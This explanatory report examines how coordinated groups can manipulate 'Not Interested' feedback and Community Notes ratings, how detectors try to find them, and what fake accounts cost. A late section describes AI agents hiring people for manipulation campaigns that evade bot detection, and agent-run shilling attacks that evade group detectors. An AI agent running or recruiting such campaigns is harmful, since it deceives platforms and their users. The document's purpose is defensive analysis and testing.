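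A group that wants to fake broad agreement must first make its accounts appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with X's public data. They assigned 100 false accounts a range of viewpoints and had each account rate 100 existing notes as a person with that viewpoint would. The model placed the accounts across a range from −0.4 to 0.4. The accounts could then all rate the same note as helpful and appear to be people from opposing sides.

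Within the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, fewer than ten ratings would have pushed as many as 7.0% of notes in the less helpful half over the threshold. The figure rises to 10.7% if raters can have any viewpoint from −1 to 1.

The researchers estimate that each note costs about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans. The estimate leaves out the preparatory ratings. At the study's rate of 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts would add $50.

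A "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's score. In effect, the model fits a straight line to the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at zero as the score. Suppose everyone with a viewpoint of −0.5 rates a note helpful. If one person at −1 then rates it not helpful, the line tilts and its height at zero goes up.

These results cover only the core model. X also recalculates scores without the 0.1% most active raters, and a note that does badly in this check needs more ratings. This is a better use of trimming than dropping heavy reporters from an average, because the check can only delay a decision. X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side as well, but an attack that already has accounts on both sides would easily meet this requirement.

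As part of the study, X added a stronger check. It recalculates each note's score from ratings that X asked contributors to give, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Attackers can therefore no longer rely on choosing which notes to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a group of attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company, and the study does not measure how well the deployed version works.

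In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how many bad raters it takes to suppress helpful notes. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The code filters out raters when fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the outcome.

The filter worked well against small numbers of bad raters. But when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they began to determine the outcomes, so their records looked good. The system then published no helpful notes. Raters who targeted only notes with one kind of bias had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every such note, and they did not affect other notes. Under less favourable conditions, such as when honest raters were polarised, as few as 5% could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

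The two studies are compatible because a few accounts can change the outcome for one note that is already near the threshold, while suppressing a whole class of notes takes a sizeable share of all raters. Requiring agreement can also block helpful notes even when every rater is honest. In Truong and colleagues' baseline simulation, which had no bad raters or polarisation, the system failed to publish 30–40% of them.

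A recommender could use the same model to count only objections that people with different tastes share. That might work for violent or misleading videos, but most "Not Interested" presses are about taste. If people who dislike football report football videos, the model would attribute those reports to taste and largely ignore them, so the platform would stop measuring much of what its users want it to reduce. A group recruited through a public post might also get past the filter without faking different tastes, because its members might already have varied viewing histories.

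### Nothing later proves a report wrong

Weighting accounts by their track records requires later evidence about whose reports were right. No later evidence can show that a "Not Interested" report was wrong, because it records only that one person did not want one item. If a member of a coordinated group reports a cooking video that everyone else enjoys, that member may just dislike cooking.

The Influence Limiter and DSybil avoid this problem by measuring only whether an account's ratings help a particular user. If Ana often reports videos that Ben reported first, the platform could give Ben's reports more weight when it predicts her risk scores. This might help protect those scores from a group that poisons the training data.

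It requires a lot of overlap, though. Together, the 7,601 reporting users in the Kuaishou data watched each video an average of 5.6 times. At the average reporting rate of 0.27% estimated above, that is about one report for every 67 videos. The whole platform would have more overlap on popular videos, but videos from the small creators who are easiest to target would still have little.

Filtering also removes evidence of whether users agree with each other. If Ben's report removes a video from Ana's feed, she can't agree or disagree with him. To get that evidence, the platform would have to keep showing her some videos it expects her to reject.

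With a shared threshold, even a perfect prediction for each video would not identify the group, because the damage is unrelated to the items reported. If the platform instead judged accounts by how far they pushed the filter beyond what others needed, an honest heavy reporter such as Eva would look as bad as a group member.

Giving more weight to accounts whose reports agree could help attackers. Two honest people will seldom report the same obscure video, but members of a coordinated group who follow a shared list will do so often, so the group could end up with the best track record on the platform.

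Discounting reports from people who watched most of the video is a weak check on false reports. De Toni and colleagues found that videos people reported on both of two viewings had an average watch time of 7.7 seconds on the first viewing, compared with 2.7 seconds for videos they reported neither time. The researchers regard a repeated report as a particularly strong sign that a video is unwanted, so discounting reports after long viewing would discard some of the best evidence. A group member could also pass the check by swiping away immediately after pressing the button.

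Asking people twice is not much better. When Kuaishou showed users a video they had already reported, the users reported it again about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, some users may have changed their minds or not bothered to report it again. A disciplined group of attackers would report the same video every time and seem more consistent than honest users.

### Whose reports stop counting

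Any system that makes accounts earn influence gives little to new users and people who rarely press "Not Interested." Suppose a platform counts only accounts with at least ten reports in a month. A coordinated group could meet that requirement in a day, but someone who watches the median 4,623 videos would have to report 0.22% of them, and 60% of reporting users on Kuaishou report less than 0.1% of what they watch.

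Discarding these honest users' reports also distorts the average. With the same assumed rates as in the trimming example, removing everyone who reports less than 0.1% would raise measured risk from 0.27% to 0.60%, making the filter stricter even without an attack. If the platform kept these users in the average but ignored their reports, measured risk would fall to 0.24%, and honest users could see more unwanted videos than the platform promised. Either way, exchangeability fails and the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

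X's use of requested ratings suggests a way to give more influence to users who rarely give feedback. Drawing calibration users at random already prevents a group from choosing its share of the sample. The recommender could also ask those users which items they would rather not have seen, instead of waiting for them to click "Not Interested".

Suppose honest users rejected 5% of items when asked. For a 25% cut, the target would be 3.75%, and the budget for 4,000 users would be about 149 after the allowance. Forty members who each rejected 2 of 20 items would use less than 3% of that budget, compared with half of the original budget of 8.0. If they rejected all 20 items, they would use 27% of the new budget.

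The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has tested such a survey in a risk-controlling recommender. The answers would also differ from spontaneous reports, since people may reject an item they would have ignored if nobody had asked. Frequent questions would annoy many users, and if honest users stopped answering while group members continued, the group's share of the sample would grow.

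## Detecting and removing coordinated accounts

Caps and weights apply to every account, coordinated or not. A platform could instead try to find coordinated accounts and remove them before it calculates the threshold. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, describes some filters that learn from known fake accounts and others that cluster accounts by behaviour and need no examples. Learning from examples is difficult here because KuaiRand, the best public source of "Not Interested" reports, does not identify coordinated accounts.

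### What a filter can use

Five kinds of evidence can point to a group, but honest users can produce all of them too.

| Evidence | What may point to a group | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | An account reports far more of its feed than most | Someone dislikes much of what they see |
| Timing | Many accounts report within a few hours | A video goes viral and many people see it the same day |
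| Overlap | Several accounts report the same videos | Several people object to the same offensive video |
| Account age | Many of the accounts are only days old | New users are still shaping their feeds |
| Links between accounts | Accounts share a device, phone number or app | A family shares a tablet |

Account-by-account checks can miss a group whose members each behave normally, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out. Members of covert groups may also avoid following one another, so researchers often link accounts that repeatedly take the same action, a method that *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes. The app each account posts from is another possible link. Including it significantly improved detection in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), but the researchers had to correct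 for popular apps that many unrelated people use. This would help less with reports, since most people presumably send them from the platform's own app.

Published accuracy figures for bot detectors are often too high because the tests compare bots with randomly chosen users, according to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026). The paper recommends comparing bots with genuine users who are just as active. For "Not Interested" feedback, that would mean comparing coordinated accounts with honest users who give it just as often.

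### A detector step by step

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, combine simple statistics with a language model to find fake users in a recommender's data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compress each user's history into a short list of numbers, and select every user whose list is too similar to someone else's.
2. Also select users whose histories contain an unusually large share of unpopular items.
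3. Give the language model the titles and descriptions of everything a selected user interacted with, plus notes on how genuine users behave.
4. Treat the user as fake if the model answers "Fake".

The third step works because attackers choose items for their effect on the recommender, so a fake account's history can make little sense for one person. Li and colleagues trained a small language model for this step and penalised it more for missing a fake user than for flagging a genuine one.

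They tested the detector on film ratings, news reading and clothing purchases, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. Each cell in the table gives the share of fake users detected, then the share of genuine users wrongly flagged, both averaged over six attacks. Two of the attacks, Random and Bandwagon, follow simple rules for filling fake histories, and the other four (PoisonRec, PipAttack, GTA and CLeaR) use machine learning. CBS and GAGE are earlier detectors.

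| Data | SemanticShield | CBS | GAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 100% / 0.07% | 95.0% / 1.59% | 40.3% / 24.87% |
| News | 99.4% / 0.24% | 86.4% / 1.67% | 83.3% / 5.25% |
| Clothing | 99.7% / 0.51% | 76.9% / 1.77% | 88.9% / 6.46% |

SemanticShield was trained on examples of all six attacks. Against two attacks that were not in its training data, GOAT and FedRecAttack, it still detected 96.7–100% of fake users and wrongly flagged at most 0.51% of genuine ones. Its detection rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had about 60 fake users, so missing one changes the rate by about 1.7 percentage points.

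All eight attacks use invented histories to promote items. Members of a coordinated group can have real histories, which would contain nothing odd for the language model to detect. A platform could instead give the model each user's reports, but an odd set of reports is weak evidence because honest people press "Not Interested" for many personal reasons.

Detectors also do worse when attackers plan for them. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), Fang, Gong and Liu trained a classifier on 800 genuine users and 800 fake ones from the same attack it would later face. On data from Yelp, a review site, fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones got a promoted item into 44% of top-ten lists. The figure was still 18% after the accounts the classifier recognised were removed. In *AlignPoison* (2026), an established detector wrongly flagged 1% of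 genuine users and caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as random selection would have caught.

### Honest heavy reporters outnumber the group

Reporting rate is the simplest evidence to check and the most closely related to damage. A platform could treat every account above a certain reporting rate as suspicious. Suppose 40 of 4,000 calibration users belong to a coordinated group, and the 3,960 honest users report at the rates De Toni and colleagues found on Kuaishou. The last column assumes that reported videos are as common in members' rebuilt lists as in their feeds.

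| Cut-off | Honest users at or above it | Group's share of suspicious accounts, if all 40 are above it | Budget the group uses if it stays just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of videos | 154 | 21% | 0.40 |
| 0.3% | 585 | 6% | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 1,580 | 2.5% | 0.04 |

Even if a filter flags only accounts with a reporting rate above 1%, about four in five flagged accounts are honest. Coordinated accounts with a rate just over 0.1% are hard to distinguish from about 1,600 honest users. For nine in ten flagged accounts to be coordinated, a filter that catches all 40 coordinated accounts could wrongly flag only four honest users, or about 0.1% of all honest users.

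But members who hide at low rates also do less damage. To use up the risk budget of 8.0, the group would need 800 members who stay just below 1%, compared with 80 who report 10%. A rate limit therefore helps even if it never identifies anyone, because members must slow down to stay under it.

The protection is weaker if members know the hidden risk scores. In the earlier LowRisk example, a member's risk rose to five times their reporting rate, so 40 members with reporting rates just below 1% could use a combined risk of up to 2.0. At 0.1%, they could use only 0.2. In De Toni and colleagues' simulation, groups without the scores did not appreciably reduce quality at 0.1%.

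The limit should apply to the number of reports counted from each account. Deleting every account above the cut-off would, like trimming, make the filter too weak for everyone else.

A reliable rate also requires a long history. If the platform looks at only 100 videos per user, one press gives a rate of 1%. With the average rates assumed earlier for each row of the Kuaishou table, about 650 honest users would then reach the cut-off by chance or habit, instead of 154.

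If the platform calibrates on all users, including the 71% who never report, only about 45 honest users would be above 1%, and the group's share of suspicious accounts would rise to nearly half. However, the risk budget would shrink to about 1.6, so group members just below the cut-off could use a quarter of it.

### When many people report the same video

Accounts that mark the same videos "Not Interested" may be coordinating, but honest users' choices overlap too. If a violent clip goes viral, thousands of strangers may press the button on it within a day. Overlap tests assume that genuine users are to some extent unique, as *Beyond Disinformation* notes, and that assumption is weakest for the videos people object to most.

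In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) try to separate suspicious overlap between accounts from ordinary overlap. They compare what two accounts shared, such as hashtags or links, and give rare items more weight. They then shuffle items among accounts to estimate how similar two equally active accounts would be by chance. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity score, about 0.74, but the probability of a score that high arising by chance was below 1% for the less active pair and over 90% for the more active pair.

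The researchers tested eight versions of the method on nine known influence operations. They measured AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen member of the operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary account. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than members.

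These tests also left out most accounts. Silva and colleagues required each account to have at least ten relevant posts and enough shared items, and only about 7% of the 152,000 accounts qualified. Reports are scarcer than posts, so a similar rule would exclude most people who press "Not Interested".

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the data used to correct for popular items may include the coordinated accounts themselves. If 40 coordinated accounts report an obscure video that one honest person also reported, the video has 41 reports and looks widely disliked, so the correction treats the accounts' overlap as less surprising than it is. The correction also ignores shared interests, so people who all dislike football could look coordinated.

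Whether any test can find a group depends on its size and how closely its members act together. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, give each pair of accounts a p-value, the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as close together in time on the same items. The strength of the group's signal is then

μ = average of (−ln p − 1) over all pairs of members

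For independent accounts, μ is zero. For a small group of k members among n accounts, the formulas give two approximate limits:

- No test is reliable if μ is below √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)).
- Known fast tests work if μ is above √n/(k − 1).

With 40 members of a coordinated group among 4,000 accounts, the limits are 0.49 for any reliable test and 1.62 for the known fast tests. In terms of p-values, the geometric mean for independent pairs is 0.37. Among pairs of members, it would have to fall to about 0.23 for a reliable test to be possible, and to 0.07 for the known fast tests to work.

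The limits fall to about 0.15 and 0.35 for a group of 400 among 40,000 accounts, although its share is still 1%. A platform should therefore search for groups among all its users, not just those in the calibration set.

A tight cluster of accounts is weak evidence of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues searched data from 26 known operations, treating each type of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag, as a separate case. In 51 cases, their theory predicted that the operation could not be detected after allowing for each account's usual daily activity. A search still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of these, but the cluster matched the real operation better than chance in only 15.

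When the researchers allowed for items going viral, half of all cases had no measurable signal, partly because many items in the data had only two users. The researchers also suspect that some operations in such datasets are unusually easy to recognise, since the platforms had already caught them.

For this reason, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores and then examined each connected group by hand. Among 4,000 users, the same rule would keep about 80 of the 8 million possible pairs.

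Members of a group that only wants to raise the shared threshold don't have to report the same videos. If they choose videos at random, or pick those with the lowest risk scores in their own feeds, their reports will rarely overlap. Overlap is more useful for detecting a campaign to bury one creator, because its members have to report that creator's videos.

### The price of fake accounts and hired people

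Sybil accounts can leave traces at registration, such as shared devices or a burst of new sign-ups. Many platforms also require a phone number, but verification codes sent to throwaway numbers are cheap. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Verification costs an average of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The University of Cambridge, where researchers developed the price index, says fake accounts for Britain and the United States are almost as cheap to verify as Russian ones. SIM card costs and photo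 ID rules make verification more expensive in Japan and Australia.

Verifying 40 accounts at TikTok's price costs $4.40, and that many accounts might be enough to influence a small creator's predicted report rate, as in the earlier invented example. Verifying the 3 million accounts in the earlier example of a 1% group would cost about $330,000 if the price didn't rise with demand. The accounts would also need believable viewing histories.

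Recruited people already have those histories, along with their own phones and accounts that may be years old. De Toni and colleagues note that this makes them harder for platforms to detect than fake profiles. At the earlier price of $0.80 to $3.00 per 100 people, each person costs 1 to 3 cents, less than one TikTok verification.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index quotes figures from a NATO research centre's 2022/2023 report, in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Buyers can check this engagement because it is public. Pressing "Not Interested" takes about as little effort as a like, but only the platform can count the presses. A buyer would have to trust the workers or ask for screenshots, which are easy to fake.

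### Accounts run by AI agents

AI agents can now recruit people for this kind of work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where agents offer paid tasks and found five social media manipulation campaigns. According to the study, these campaigns evade bot detection because real people own and operate the accounts. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for such a task and submitted a screenshot, but was never paid.

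Agents can also run the accounts themselves. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), they divided harmful actions among fake users with different roles and avoided synchronized activity. All five detectors tested, including two designed to find groups, were worse at detecting this attack than earlier attacks.

Some methods for finding AI-run accounts depend on what the accounts write. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, looks for signs of machine-generated text in a user's posts, but pressing "Not Interested" leaves no text to examine. Viewing habits might help identify these accounts. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that popularity explained their behaviour better than stable personal tastes did. The paper suggests that platforms for people identify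 agents and exclude them from training data.

An agent that copies a real person's viewing history would not show this pattern. Proof that software runs an account would not establish that the account is part of an attack, since an honest user might let an agent clean up their feed.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on freedom of expression and public debate. Under Article 34(2), these assessments must consider intentional manipulation, including coordinated or automated activity. A campaign to suppress a creator or political topic would fall under this duty more clearly than one that fills feeds with repeats. Platforms must also assess these risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them.

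The article does not say how much influence a group may have or how many honest users a detector may accuse. A platform has to set those limits itself, and De Toni and colleagues argue that it should test for manipulation before it deploys a risk-controlling recommender widely. Building on their simulation, a platform could do this in five steps:

1. Take a month of logs from all users, including those who never report, and choose a random 1% to act as the group.
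2. Replace their reports with those that each attack strategy would produce. The platform knows its own risk scores, so it can test LowRisk directly.
3. Recalculate the threshold, then measure recommendation quality, repeated videos and the exposure of topics and small creators for everyone else.
4. Retrain the risk model on the altered logs and measure again, since the published simulation kept that model fixed.
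5. Run the detectors, and count how many members they miss and how many other users they accuse.

The platform should repeat the test with different group sizes and with reporting rates just below its own limits. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends testing on newer data, so the platform should also tune its detectors on one month of data and test them on a later month. Some of the other users the detectors flag may belong to a real group already in the logs, so the false-alarm count is an upper estimate.

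Researchers cannot learn from logs how people would react to a feed full of repeats. A live trial could recruit 4,000 volunteers, give them their own shared threshold and ask 40 of them to follow an attack strategy. Outside researchers could repeat the log-based test if they had the data. Vetted researchers can request access to data from very large platforms under Article 40 of the Act.
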